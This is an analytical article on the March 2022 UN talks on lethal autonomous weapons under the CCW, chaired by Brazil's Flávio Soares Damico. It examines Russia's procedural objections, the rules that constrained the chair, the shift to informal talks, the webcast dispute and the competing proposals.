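# Flávio Soares Damico and Russia's procedural objections at the March 2022 UN talks on autonomous weapons

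## The Group, its rules and its new chair

Flávio Soares Damico, a Brazilian ambassador, chaired the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The term used in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Damico opened the first of the year's two sessions in Geneva on 7 March, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia's delegation held up the agenda for two days before he moved the talks into an informal format. His options depended on rules much older than the dispute and on a mandate that governments had agreed, without much enthusiasm, three months earlier.

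### The Convention and the Group

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that opened for signature in 1981. The CCW restricts particular weapons through five separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally be a sixth protocol.

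At the start of 2022, 125 states had joined the Convention. These "High Contracting Parties" meet once a year. Every five years they also hold a larger Review Conference, which sets the mandates for work under the treaty. Other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may attend as observers, according to the United Nations' *Meetings and documents* page.

The CCW debate on autonomous weapons began in 2013, according to *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Vincent Boulanin's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Informal expert meetings followed from 2014 to 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts, in Decision 1 of the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), and the Group began work in 2017.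 Any party may send a delegation, and the delegates speak for their governments, despite the Group's name. In 2022, 73 parties, including Russia and Ukraine, took part over two sessions. The Group cannot adopt a treaty, but it writes a report with recommendations for the annual meeting of the parties.

Both the Group and the meetings above it decide by consensus, which in CCW practice means without a vote and without formal objection. According to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), this "allows a single country to block a proposal". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting that September, the chair describes a proposal, asks whether he may take it that the committee agrees, sees no objection and announces that it is so decided.

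The usual defence of this arrangement is that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024, Brazil's delegation considered the presence of all the major players a clear advantage of the Group, but no excuse for putting off regulation indefinitely (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

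### What 2021 left behind

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was supposed to produce more than further talks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged it to agree on "an ambitious plan" for restricting some types of autonomous weapon, according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*. Boulanin writes that many delegations saw the conference as the moment to show that the CCW was more than a forum for discussion.

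The Group had already given it little to work with. Its 2021 chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, could not get consensus on a substantive report. Boulanin puts much of the blame on Russia, with India and Cuba also opposing most of the draft. Pecsteen turned the draft into a summary under his own name, which committed nobody. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, names Russia and the United States as the two states that had used consensus to impede binding restrictions. The two accounts are compatible, since Boulanin is explaining what happened to one report and Klare the lack of movement towards a treaty over several years. Russia was therefore not the only obstacle before March 2022.

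The Review Conference adopted a new mandate for the Group, and delegations had negotiated most of the text in private beforehand. Boulanin describes it as largely the old mandate with minor adjustments. Under it, the Group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", wording broad enough to allow a treaty, a code of conduct or neither. Experts told Klare that this was not a mandate for substantive work on a binding measure.

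Sixteen states, including Brazil, responded with a joint statement condemning the abuse of consensus. It did not name Russia, but Boulanin has no doubt that Russia was the target. Klare reports that Brazil also joined Chile and Mexico in stating explicitly that they were willing to seek a treaty outside the CCW. The next chair would therefore come from a government that had publicly complained about the consensus rule he would have to work under.

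### The mandate for 2022

The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) quotes the mandate in full. The mandate gave the Group ten days in Geneva, which the conference split into two sessions, 7–11 March and 25–29 July. It required consensus both for conducting the Group's work and for adopting its report. The first requirement was the one that mattered in March, because it applied to the running of the meeting as well as the final text. The mandate also applied the Review Conference's rules of procedure to the Group *mutatis mutandis*, meaning with any changes the Group's different nature required.

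Under a separate decision, the year's CCW meetings were to take place "in in-person format in accordance with the regular practice under CCW". The decision made no provision for delegates to join by video, which became more important when Russia said that sanctions kept its experts from travelling. The mandate called for the "widest possible participation" of the parties. It linked that aim to the CCW's Sponsorship Programme, a fund that helps delegates attend, but did not make anyone's attendance a condition for holding a session.

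### How Damico became chair

Damico was Brazil's Special Representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms control agreements. He was a conventional choice to chair the Group, because diplomats in such posts usually cover several disarmament treaties and the CCW also meets in Geneva.

The parties designated him on 11 February 2022 by a written silence procedure, as the mandate required. Under this procedure, the organisers circulate a proposal in writing and set a deadline. The proposal is adopted by consensus, without a meeting, unless even one party objects in writing by then. The process can be quick. In June 2026, a group of Western states nominated a Swiss ambassador to preside over the next Review Conference, and the parties endorsed him by the same method seven days later.

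Russia could therefore have blocked Damico's appointment, but it let the nomination through, whatever it thought of Brazil's statements in December. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, thirteen days after the designation and eleven days before the session opened. Damico had less than four weeks as chair before his first meeting, and for almost half of that time two of the Group's parties were at war with each other.

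Preparations had gone ahead as usual. On 21 February, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) issued registration instructions for a session in Room XX of the Palais des Nations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists three papers for March: a provisional agenda, a provisional programme of work and a "non-paper" by the chair, meaning a discussion text without official status. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, campaigns for a treaty, but nobody disputes the list.

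Damico kept his standing through 2022. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention, who include Russia, later set up a working group to strengthen that treaty. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) names him as its elected chair.

### What the rules let a chair do

The Group's report refers to the rules "as adopted by the Sixth Review Conference". Those are the rules the parties drew up for the Fifth Review Conference in document CCW/CONF.V/4, which Boulanin cites; the chair of the September 2026 meeting confirmed the link. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contains an earlier version. Its numbering matches the citations at later meetings: Rule 6 on vice-presidents, Rule 24 on the right of reply, Rule 35 on the main committees, and Chapter 10 on observers. The wording of individual rules may have changed since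 2006, so the older text is a good guide to the rules that bound Damico but doesn't establish their exact wording.

The 2006 text has no rule on adopting an agenda, the question that stopped the March session. It doesn't state who may object, what happens if someone does, or whether a meeting can proceed without an agenda. Adopting the agenda is treated like any other decision, and Rule 34 refers all decisions to Article 8 of the Convention, which covers review and amendment. For the Group, the words "by consensus" in its mandate determine how the agenda is adopted.

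Under Rule 19, the chair opens and closes meetings, directs the discussion, gives delegates the floor and rules on points of order. He has "complete control of the proceedings", subject to the other rules, and remains under the authority of the conference. He can put a question to the delegates and announce their decision, but he cannot decide it for them.

Under Rule 20, a delegate may at any time raise a point of order, which is an objection to the way the meeting is being run. The chair must decide it at once. Any delegate may then appeal, and the ruling stands unless the conference overrules it. This seems to favour the chair in a body that decides by consensus, because overruling him would take the agreement of everyone, including those who agreed with him. But the rules give little support for a chair to use this power to rule an objection to the agenda out of order, because a ruling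 settles how the debate proceeds, while adopting the agenda is a decision of the states. A chair who did so would also have risked the consensus he needed for a report in July.

Other rules could shorten an argument without ending it. Rule 21 requires the chair to limit speeches on procedural questions to five minutes, but limiting how often each delegation may speak needs a decision of the meeting. Under Rule 25, a delegate may move to adjourn, and the meeting decides on the motion without debate. Because decisions require consensus, a state that wants a session postponed can also be blocked by other states' objections. Under Rule 52, the conference may decide to suspend a rule, normally with 24 hours' notice.

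Rule 44 makes plenary meetings public unless the body decides otherwise, "for instance for the negotiation of proposals", and Rule 45 makes working groups private as a general rule. The 2006 text does not mention informal meetings. UNODA announced a live webcast for the Group's sessions in 2022. There are no official minutes because the parties had decided in 2016 to keep summary records only for the final sessions of certain other CCW meetings. The Group's report covers the March week in four sentences. Readers have to rely on the webcast and on notes by observers, many of whom were campaigners, for most of what delegates said.

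Chapter 10 covers those observers and sets different rules for different types. UN bodies, other intergovernmental organisations and the International Committee of the Red Cross may participate in the deliberations. Non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings and submit written contributions, but under Rule 49 they may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. Russia has argued since 2023 that the chapter gives observers no automatic right to speak. The 2006 wording gives this argument some support in the case of campaign groups, but much less in the case of the Red Cross. According to Varella's account of the 2024 meeting, Austria replied that the text is clearly meant to let observers take an active part, and that a point of order is sufficient if one of them strays into politics.

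### The steps before substance

The provisional agenda covered both sessions of 2022. Its order appears in the programme of work attached to the Group's report:

1. The chair opens the meeting.
2. The Group adopts its agenda.
3. The Group confirms the rules of procedure.
4. The Group organises its work, which includes looking at the chair's timetable.
5. The Group considers proposals and possible measures on autonomous weapons.

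Only the fifth item is about weapons. Other matters follow it and then, in the last session of the year, the report. The chair can take the first step alone, but every party present must agree to the agenda and the rules. The order is slightly odd, because the Group takes its first decision before it has confirmed the rules for taking decisions. The Group wasn't really without rules in 2022, though, since the Review Conference had already applied them and fixed consensus as the method.

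Delegations normally deal with these items quickly. In July 2022 the Group adopted the agenda, confirmed the rules and considered the timetable in a single meeting. In September 2026 Russia made a long statement about observers when the rules came up for confirmation, then let the Group confirm them.

But a party can use any of these formalities to stop a meeting. In March 2022 Damico's session got no further than the second item. In November 2024 the annual meeting of the parties stalled over the rules of procedure. Russia would confirm them only with new limits on observers, others refused, and the meeting went ahead informally. In 2026 Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the Seventh Review Conference, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The conference ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose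 legal status is not settled, in talks that will run until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

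## Russia's objections and the replies, 7–8 March

Damico opened the session on Monday, 7 March, and the Group watched a video statement by Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The Group then had to adopt its agenda, but it still hadn't done so by the end of Tuesday.

### Two days without an agenda

Most delegations condemned Russia's behaviour in their statements on the first day, according to Boulanin, and the Russian delegation hit back. It also asked the Group to postpone the session. It gave several reasons, but the published accounts describe only its claim that sanctions on travel discriminated against it.

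Campaigners' accounts are harsher in tone. Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022) describes a delegation that resisted opening the meeting and then repeatedly took the floor to block basic procedural decisions. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with a Harvard Law School clinic whose team watched both days by livestream, Russia alone stopped the formal talks. Both organisations want a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, and a wasted session helps their argument. But Boulanin, writing for a research institute, agrees with them on the request to postpone, the complaint about sanctions and the two days of deadlock.

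The sittings seem to have been short. A normal day in July ran from 10:00 to 13:00 and from 15:00 to 18:00. For the Monday in March, the UN's *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2022), a set of room timetables, has entries for 11:45 to 13:00 and 15:00 to 15:30, and another UN entry starts at 15:30 with no end time. The UN entry for Tuesday runs from 15:00 to 16:55. These are bookings, which may be incomplete and don't explain the gaps. A late start on Monday would fit the claim that Russia resisted the opening, and the breaks would fit private consultations by the chair, but routine booking changes could produce the same pattern.

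Delegations spent part of Monday on speeches about the war and Russia's answers to them, so Russia's objection didn't take up all of the time. Still, no account names any other delegation that opposed the agenda, which gives the campaigners good grounds to blame Russia for the deadlock.

### Russia's case

Observers summarised the complaint about travel differently. According to Boulanin, Russia complained that some of its experts could not fly directly from Moscow to Geneva. Acheson (2022), in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, a report for Reaching Critical Will, writes that sanctions had made the journey more difficult. Human Rights Watch writes that Russian representatives were unable to travel at all, "ostensibly" because of sanctions. *AI-Influenced Weapons Need Better Regulation*, a Scientific American opinion article by a regular attendee of the talks, reports Russia's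 complaint that sanctions made it impossible to participate properly. The claim about direct flights is the narrowest and the easiest to defend.

Russian delegates did face a real obstacle in getting to Geneva. On 28 February, a week before the session, Switzerland closed its airspace to all flights from Russia and all aircraft with Russian markings. EU countries had also closed theirs to Russian planes. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had planned to be in Geneva on 28 February and 1 March for meetings of the UN Human Rights Council and the Conference on Disarmament. The Russian embassy announced that the trip was cancelled because of the EU ban, as reported in Interfax's *Lavrov's visit to Geneva canceled after his plane banned* (2022), and the foreign ministry said it had appealed to the UN Secretariat "to no avail". According to the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, quoted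 in TASS's *UN unable to create conditions for Russian delegation’s arrival to Geneva event*, the Secretary-General himself had replied that the UN could not create the conditions for the delegation to come.

In an interview with the newspaper *Izvestia* (translated in Embassy Life's *Interview of the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, argued that a UN event is separate from Russia's bilateral relations with European or other states. He therefore considered it illegal to keep Lavrov away, and also counterproductive, because it stopped Russia from conveying its position. Gatilov was discussing Lavrov's trip, not autonomous weapons, but if governments may not use their airspace to decide which ministers reach a UN meeting, the same should hold for technical experts.

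Russia could also point to the Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which had just postponed a review for lack of a Russian delegation. The Committee had planned to examine Russia's record with 30 Russian delegates on 3 and 4 March. In its press release, which appears as Scoop's *Russia* (2022), it regretted that the delegation "could not travel to Geneva", mentioned the Swiss airspace closure and said it expected Russia at its July session. The same release expressed "extreme concern" at the invasion, which suggests that the Committee did not postpone the review as a favour to Russia.

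The Group's mandate also gave Russia some support. It called for wide participation and for the Group to bring in "expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects", and the sessions were to be in person. The strongest case for Russia that the mandate and Russia's public statements allow is that several participating states had cut the direct route for Russia's specialists at a week's notice, and now expected Russia to discuss limits on its weapons without those specialists. Observers don't report the Russian delegation putting it quite like this.

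### The replies

Acheson gives the fullest account of how other delegations replied. Switzerland denied having any travel restrictions that would stop Russian government officials from entering the country. This answered the charge of exclusion but not the complaint about flights, because Switzerland had itself closed the direct route.

On flights, Germany argued that travel from Moscow was less convenient than before but still possible, so the Russian delegation had deliberately chosen not to bring anyone from the capital. Germany also objected to Russia presenting itself as the injured party, saying that Ukraine was the victim and that the sanctions were a consequence of Russia's illegal war.

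The United Kingdom responded to another part of Russia's claim, that everyone else should wait. It said that COVID travel rules had kept it and a few other states from attending the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, and that it had not held up the conference. This was a good precedent, and the conference was more important than the March meeting because it set the Group's mandate. But Britain may not have been entirely absent. Human Rights Watch lists it among the states that opposed a binding protocol at the conference, so diplomats already in Geneva may have spoken for it. If so, its situation was even more like Russia's in March. Russia could have replied that the COVID rules weren't designed to put pressure on Britain, whereas governments in the room had imposed the sanctions deliberately. That difference helps explain Russia's anger, but it doesn't make a missing expert more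 necessary to a meeting.

The European Union replied on 10 March, after the deadlock. In *EU lines to take* (2022), a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU regretted the loss of two days to procedural issues "that fall outside the scope of the Convention". This reply is weaker than Germany's because, although the sanctions were outside the Convention's scope, whether a party can get its delegates to a CCW meeting is surely a CCW matter.

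Portugal answered the complaint of "discrimination" by pointing out that only three women had spoken on the first day, one of them for a state, and by raising the exclusion of civil society organisations.

Other delegations worried more about the dispute's effect on the forum than about flights. Ireland warned that the CCW's credibility problem would become a crisis if individual delegations kept using procedure as a weapon against substantive discussion. New Zealand said the Group's inability to manage the situation "must look increasingly bizarre" to outsiders. It added that people were being killed, which should give the work some urgency.

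The French ambassador described the shelling of cities, refugees in flight and the deaths of children. He insisted that he was speaking "clinically, coldly, without anger", but predicted that the Russians would accuse him of losing his cool. Acheson criticises him for disclaiming emotion, arguing that it belongs in a debate about weapons that kill without human control. The ambassador's speech explained why governments had imposed sanctions but, like most of Monday's condemnations, had little bearing on whether the Group could adopt an agenda. The condemnations were justified, but they could not persuade Russia, the one delegation whose agreement the chair needed.

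### Difficulty, exclusion and remote participation

If Switzerland had refused to admit any Russian delegates, Russia would have had a strong case for postponement. The other states could have taken decisions while Russia was unable to object and still called them consensus, which would have been a serious wrong.

Russia had diplomats in the room, and they used its veto for two days, but they lacked specialist advice from Moscow. Such advice can matter a good deal when a group is settling the wording of a text, but this session was a long way from that stage. States submitted the main proposals just before the session or during it, according to Acheson, and most delegations that took part in the later discussion asked clarifying questions and gave first reactions. The Group's report was not due until July. Russia could have let the talks begin and asked for an assurance that the Group would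 settle nothing of substance before Russian experts had studied the papers. None of the accounts mentions such a request.

The Human Rights Committee's postponement is a poor precedent for the same reason. The Committee was meeting with one government to discuss that government's record, and without the 30 delegates it had nobody to question. The Group had dozens of other participants who could discuss autonomous weapons without Russia's experts.

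Later events partly support Germany's claim that the experts' absence was a choice. Boulanin notes that Russia sent a full delegation in July, when it continued to raise procedural objections. European restrictions had not gone away, and in March 2023 a Russian deputy foreign minister was still blaming them for Lavrov's absence from the Conference on Disarmament, according to TASS. Experts could evidently reach Geneva despite the restrictions, but by July they had had months to find a route, compared with a week in March. Some may well have been unable to rearrange the journey in time. That would make the complaint sincere, but it would not justify keeping everyone else from starting.

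A video link might have solved the problem, but neither the United Nations report nor the observers' accounts record anyone requesting, offering or refusing one. The decision to meet in person would have been an obstacle, although the Group still played Nakamitsu's video, and other bodies in Geneva were fairly flexible at the time. Lavrov gave the Conference on Disarmament a pre-recorded address on 1 March, as SABC News reported, and Gatilov spoke at the same meeting, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Continues High-Level Segment* (2022). Russia therefore conveyed its position there despite the cancelled trip. Lavrov also sent a video message to the Human Rights Council that day, and more than a hundred diplomats walked out as it was about to start, according to The Geneva Observer's *The war in Ukraine is transforming the dynamics of International Geneva*.

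A recording does not let a delegate negotiate, but that month the Conference on Disarmament also let a Japanese representative take part remotely, for which Japan thanked the president, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Hears Statements on the Situation in Ukraine* (2022). If Russia's main concern was getting advice from experts in Moscow, some form of remote access was the obvious request. Instead, Stop Killer Robots reports, Russia opposed continuing the webcast once the talks became informal, which closed off the easiest way for those experts to follow them.

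### Earlier disputes in Geneva

Russia had delayed another UN disarmament group a month earlier, before the airspace closures it later complained about. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had set up this working group on reducing threats in space after a campaign led by the United Kingdom. The group met in Geneva on 7 February to plan its work and intended to hold its first formal session a week later. Russia raised so many procedural concerns that the session was delayed, perhaps until May, according to Bedard (2022), in *Russia Delays UN Space Threats Group*.

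The Russian representative argued then that diplomats had had too little time to prepare since the group's creation on 24 December. He also complained that Russia's version of the group's charter differed from what states had agreed on future meetings and civil society participation. Neither objection concerned travel or was absurd, and six weeks from Christmas Eve is a short time to prepare for a new negotiation. The episode shows that Russia was willing to postpone disarmament talks on procedural grounds even without sanctions to prompt it, and Russia had just learned that this could work. It doesn't prove that the travel complaint in March was a pretext.

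On 3 March, four days before Damico's session, Russia raised a different procedural objection in the Conference on Disarmament, which was meeting to hear statements about Ukraine. Russia and several other delegations argued that the president, Alicia Victoria Arango Olmos of Colombia, had called the meeting without naming an agenda item or consulting all the members. She cited past practice and gave the floor to the speakers on her list, and the Russian delegation walked out, according to UN Geneva's *At Plenary Meeting of the Conference on Disarmament, Speakers Address Situation* (2022).

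At a later plenary, according to UN Geneva, Russia demanded that the Conference treat the findings of the 3 March meeting as invalid for lack of consensus. Syria and Belarus agreed that the meeting had broken the rules. France and Switzerland defended the president. Switzerland said that none of the plenaries during its 2018 presidency had a set topic, and that no state had complained.

Damico, who represented Brazil in the same Conference, could not simply copy Arango Olmos's approach, because he needed the states to adopt an agenda and the Russian diplomats stayed in the room to refuse consent. She had only needed to let delegates speak, and she could point to earlier meetings held without a set topic.

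## The move to informal talks, 9–11 March

By Tuesday evening Damico had three of the meeting's five days left and still no agenda. He could keep seeking consensus, adjourn, rule Russia's objection out of order, or let delegations talk outside the formal meeting.

### The options

Continuing to look for agreement was the safest course under the rules. If it had worked, the Group would have kept its webcast and its power to take decisions, and nobody could have accused the chair of exceeding his authority. But it would have taken time, and the Group had already used two of its ten days for the year. Russia had asked for a postponement, so each further day without an agenda gave it part of what it wanted. Damico had also been fairly patient compared with a later chair. When Russia held up the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024, the chair moved to informal talks after one day, which included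 several hours of closed-door consultations, according to Varella.

An adjournment would have given Russia time to bring its specialists and might have led to a fully formal session later. But delegations that thought Russia's complaint was baseless would have had to agree to it. The Review Conference had also fixed the dates and approved the costs, and the Group had no obvious way to schedule replacement days. A break of a few hours for private talks was easier to arrange, but it would help only if Russia was willing to change its position.

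Ruling against Russia would have been quick, but it had a weak legal basis, because states decide whether to adopt an agenda. The United Nations' 2006 draft of the rules also lets a chair call speakers to order if their remarks are irrelevant to the question under discussion. If the chair had applied that power evenly, he would have cut off Monday's condemnations of the invasion as well as Russia's answers. A delegate could have moved to close the debate, but that would only have led sooner to a decision that Russia could block.

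Informal talks need no agenda, and the 2006 rules do not mention them. Boulanin writes that the normal rules and procedures do not govern such talks, so a state has much less basis for a procedural objection. However, delegations cannot decide anything in them and cannot be sure that their statements will count later. In the longer term, a state that blocks a meeting and sees it downgraded may well try the same thing again.

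The Group could not make decisions in informal talks, but this mattered less in March than it would have in July, when the Group had to adopt its report. Based on the rules alone, informal talks were the only way to discuss weapons that week without either Russia's agreement to an agenda or a ruling of doubtful validity.

### Damico's decision

Damico moved the session into an informal format on Wednesday, 9 March. Boulanin writes that the chair "decided" to do so, and Stop Killer Robots writes that he "took the initiative". Acheson gives Russia a larger part, writing that it allowed substantive discussion to begin only in informal mode. These accounts are compatible, because the chair could choose the format but Russia's refusal to adopt an agenda had left him no formal alternative. The United Nations report records that the Group "held its meetings in an informal format" from 9 to 11 March,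 without giving a reason or naming who made the choice.

The talks may have switched to an informal format at a short sitting on Wednesday morning. The UN timetable has an entry for 10:40 to 11:00, and another UN entry starts at 11:00. A brief formal meeting to announce the new format would explain these times, but neither entry states its purpose.

Very little of what Damico said about the March session is on the public record. *Should We Be Optimistic About the Recent UN Talks on Killer Robots?* (2022), an opinion essay by two Brazilian researchers in PassBlue, reports that he compared the Group to a dog chasing its tail, which suggests he was frustrated by the circular argument. But the essay doesn't date the remark or connect it with the change of format, and none of the published accounts quotes him explaining his decision. He may have wanted to save what was left of the week, avoid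 a confrontation with Russia, or both.

### Decisions and records

The Group could not adopt anything in these three days, including its agenda, which had to wait until 25 July. More seriously, the informal format ended both the live stream and the webcast recording, according to Stop Killer Robots. There were no official minutes, so the recording had been the nearest thing to a full account of what delegations said.

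In a statement at the talks on 10 March, published by the EEAS, the European Union credited Damico's "skilful leadership" with finally getting the Group to substantive work, but said it deeply regretted having to work "in an informal mode only". It argued that formal discussions put official views on record, make the talks transparent, and include international organisations and civil society.

### The webcast dispute

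When the talks became informal, Stop Killer Robots asked for the live stream to continue. The group says Damico supported the request and Russia blocked it. Acheson also writes that the live stream ended at Russia's insistence, and that some delegations reportedly regretted this.

These two sources are not independent, because the participants' list in the United Nations report shows Acheson's organisation, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, as a member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Boulanin does not mention the dispute, and none of the accounts gives Russia's reasons. Still, the campaign made the request, so it was well placed to know what happened to it. The EU's complaint about transparency is also consistent with the campaign's account.

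If the story is right, Russia could still veto the chair's plans in the informal talks. Informal talks take no decisions, so it isn't clear what entitled one delegation to stop the broadcast. The 2006 rules do not mention webcasts. It is also unclear from the accounts whether Damico lacked the authority to continue the webcast without general agreement, or had it and chose not to use it. This matters for judging him, because the loss of the webcast did more than anything else to shut people out.

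### Who could still take part

Observers who were already in Geneva could stay in the room and speak. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, addressed the delegations on Thursday; his text is in *Interventions by Article 36 at the UN CCW GGE* (Moyes 2022). The campaign also delivered a statement. Campaign groups need permission to speak even in formal meetings, so the switch to informal talks probably left those who had travelled no worse off.

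Once the talks became informal, journalists, campaigners abroad and officials in capitals could no longer watch. Acheson points out that some delegates could not travel because of the pandemic, war or lack of money. She calls this "actual discrimination", in contrast to the slights Russia complained of. Small delegations probably suffered most, since a diplomat who covers several forums alone depends heavily on advice from home.

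Reaching Critical Will, which normally publishes detailed notes on CCW meetings, could not follow the discussions either. Acheson warns that its report on these days relies on second-hand accounts and only sketches the scope of the discussions, and many of its sentences contain "reportedly" or "apparently". The best evidence for 9–11 March is therefore the participants' own texts: the proposals, the EU's statement and Moyes's text. They are good evidence of what some participants wanted, but not of how delegations answered each other or whether anyone changed position.

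### Three proposals

The discussion centred on three papers, which were based on different views of whether existing international humanitarian law is enough. This law governs conduct in war and includes, for example, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

The United Kingdom proposed a document explaining how that law applies to autonomous weapons, together with agreed best practice. The idea came from Portugal and others, who had suggested a compendium like the Montreux Document on private military companies or the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations. Some delegations supported it. Several others thought it might be useful but far from sufficient, because it took the development and use of the weapons for granted. Stop Killer Robots argued that the paper's open questions showed that the interpretation of the law was not settled. If so, national policies could fill the gaps in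 different ways, which the campaign saw as a reason to agree on international rules.

Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed non-binding principles and good practices. Several delegations reportedly considered this a reasonable compromise given the Group's divisions. New Zealand objected that the proposal drew heavily on the 2021 chair's summary but omitted the prohibitions and restrictions in it, and that it seemed to permit systems that select targets without a human operator. The Palestinian delegation argued that voluntary measures would let each state decide what to implement, leaving civilians' protection dependent on national legislation. It also noted that the sponsors were themselves exploring military uses of artificial intelligence, and feared that such weapons would be tested in the global south.

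Moyes looked for something to build on in the same paper, which acknowledged that unintended bias in an AI system could lead to attacks on civilians. He asked how states could consider it lawful to field a system with such a bias. More broadly, he complained that some of the proposals discussed "risk mitigation" without describing the risks.

The third paper, a "roadmap" towards a new protocol, came from Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. It proposed that the Group recognise the common ground its members had already reached, set it out in a report to the parties, and recommend negotiating a protocol on that basis. The Philippines said that many common understandings already existed, but that opponents of progress had kept them off the record in 2021. The plan's weakness was that every step needed consensus,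 so the same states could do this again.

Acheson writes that the sponsors introduced the roadmap midway through the session, so other governments had at most a few days to study it. A few delegations apparently still gave general statements, and some thought it too early to discuss specific proposals. South Korea said common understanding was at an early stage, although it had co-sponsored one of the papers. Israel asked delegations to "avoid apocalyptic imagery".

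States' positions showed some signs of convergence. Spain reportedly suggested putting elements of the US-led paper into the proposed protocol. This would fit the "two-tier" approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Moyes told the meeting that a clear majority of states had supported this structure by the end of 2021, including some that did not want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots also saw considerable overlap between the papers on the need for human control and on limits to where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate. It listed the relevance of ethics as another shared point, but this seems overstated, because Acheson reports that many delegations complained that ethics was missing from the British and US-led proposals.

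### Russia's silence

Boulanin reports that the Russian delegation generally spoke only to answer statements about Ukraine, and he interprets its silence as a sign of opposition. The silence would also be consistent with Russia's complaint that it lacked its experts, although a delegation without experts can still ask questions. Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper for a German research institute, write that Russia "boycotted" the March round. That is too strong, since Russian diplomats attended and used their power to block decisions. But the effect on the substance was much the same, because the other delegations learned little about which parts of the proposals Russia might accept, and they would need its consent in July.

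### The chair's questions and the closing statement

Damico's main contribution on substance was the non-paper, a list of guiding questions for the discussion. According to Acheson, a few delegations welcomed it as a way to focus future talks. A list of questions suited a meeting whose delegations could not agree, and it gave Russia no text to reject, but nothing in the accounts suggests that it had much effect that week.

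On Friday afternoon Switzerland read a joint statement for 23 delegations. They included all ten sponsors of the roadmap, as well as Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, but not Brazil. The statement asked the Group to adopt several "sign posts" for its work, including the central place of the human element in the use of force and the need for "effective and multilaterally agreed rules, limits, and prohibitions". It warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if its deliberations led to a substantive outcome that matched the issue's urgency.

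Boulanin counts the resulting working paper among those that expressly call for a binding instrument. The passages Acheson quotes are more cautious, and a government could support "agreed rules" without committing to a protocol. This cautious wording may have helped the roadmap's sponsors attract thirteen more delegations. The statement was the clearest political result of the informal days, although it committed only the governments that joined it.

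### Reactions to the format

Most published reactions combined relief with complaint. Acheson welcomed the three days the Group had salvaged, but took the loss of formal status and the webcast as proof that the issue needed a new forum. Stop Killer Robots wrote that the informal format "allowed a conversation at least", though with less energy than usual because delegates expected Russia to keep blocking serious work. It thought one intransigent delegation had again prevailed over the majority. The campaign also told the meeting that the two lost days and the cutting of the live feed were "a damning indictment" of the forum's prospects.

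The complaint is only partly right. Russia did not get the postponement it had asked for, and it could not stop other governments from discussing a treaty in its presence. But it did deny those talks formal status and, if the campaign's account is correct, a public audience. The other delegations therefore held their discussion on worse terms than the Review Conference had promised.

Some of the disappointment remained in July, when Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wrote that some representatives were admitting privately that the talks may have failed. The most favourable assessment of Damico is Völkerrechtsblog's *What Have the Recent UN Attempts to Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons Brought?* (2022), by the same two researchers who reported his remark about the dog. They credit him with changing the mood by July, but mainly because of diplomacy and consultations between the sessions. They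 describe the March session itself as "choppy waters".

### The cybersecurity working group

Less than three weeks later, another UN group also moved to informal talks. The Open-Ended Working Group on cybersecurity met in New York from 28 March to 1 April, but could not adopt its programme of work because members had not agreed on how companies, campaign groups and other outsiders could take part. The chair, Burhan Gafoor, suspended the formal meeting and continued informally, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025 2nd substantive session* (2022).

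This time the United Kingdom proposed the informal format, with support from the EU, the United States and other Western governments. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* (2022) records that Iran warned the format could undermine the status of the process, did not fit the group's programme and budget, and would complicate its annual report. Brazil, Indonesia and Russia said it was unclear whether the final report would take note of national statements made informally. Russia, whose objections had pushed the Geneva talks into this format, now accused a group of Western countries of blocking the work in New York "from within". The concern about status was reasonable whoever raised it, and Damico's own government, Brazil, shared it.

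China, Cuba, Indonesia and several others suggested that the group set the programme of work aside and discuss substance formally, as it had at its first session in December. Britain objected that this would only postpone the question of outside participation again. A similar arrangement in Geneva would have preserved the formal record, but it would have needed Russia's consent. No account records anyone proposing it there.

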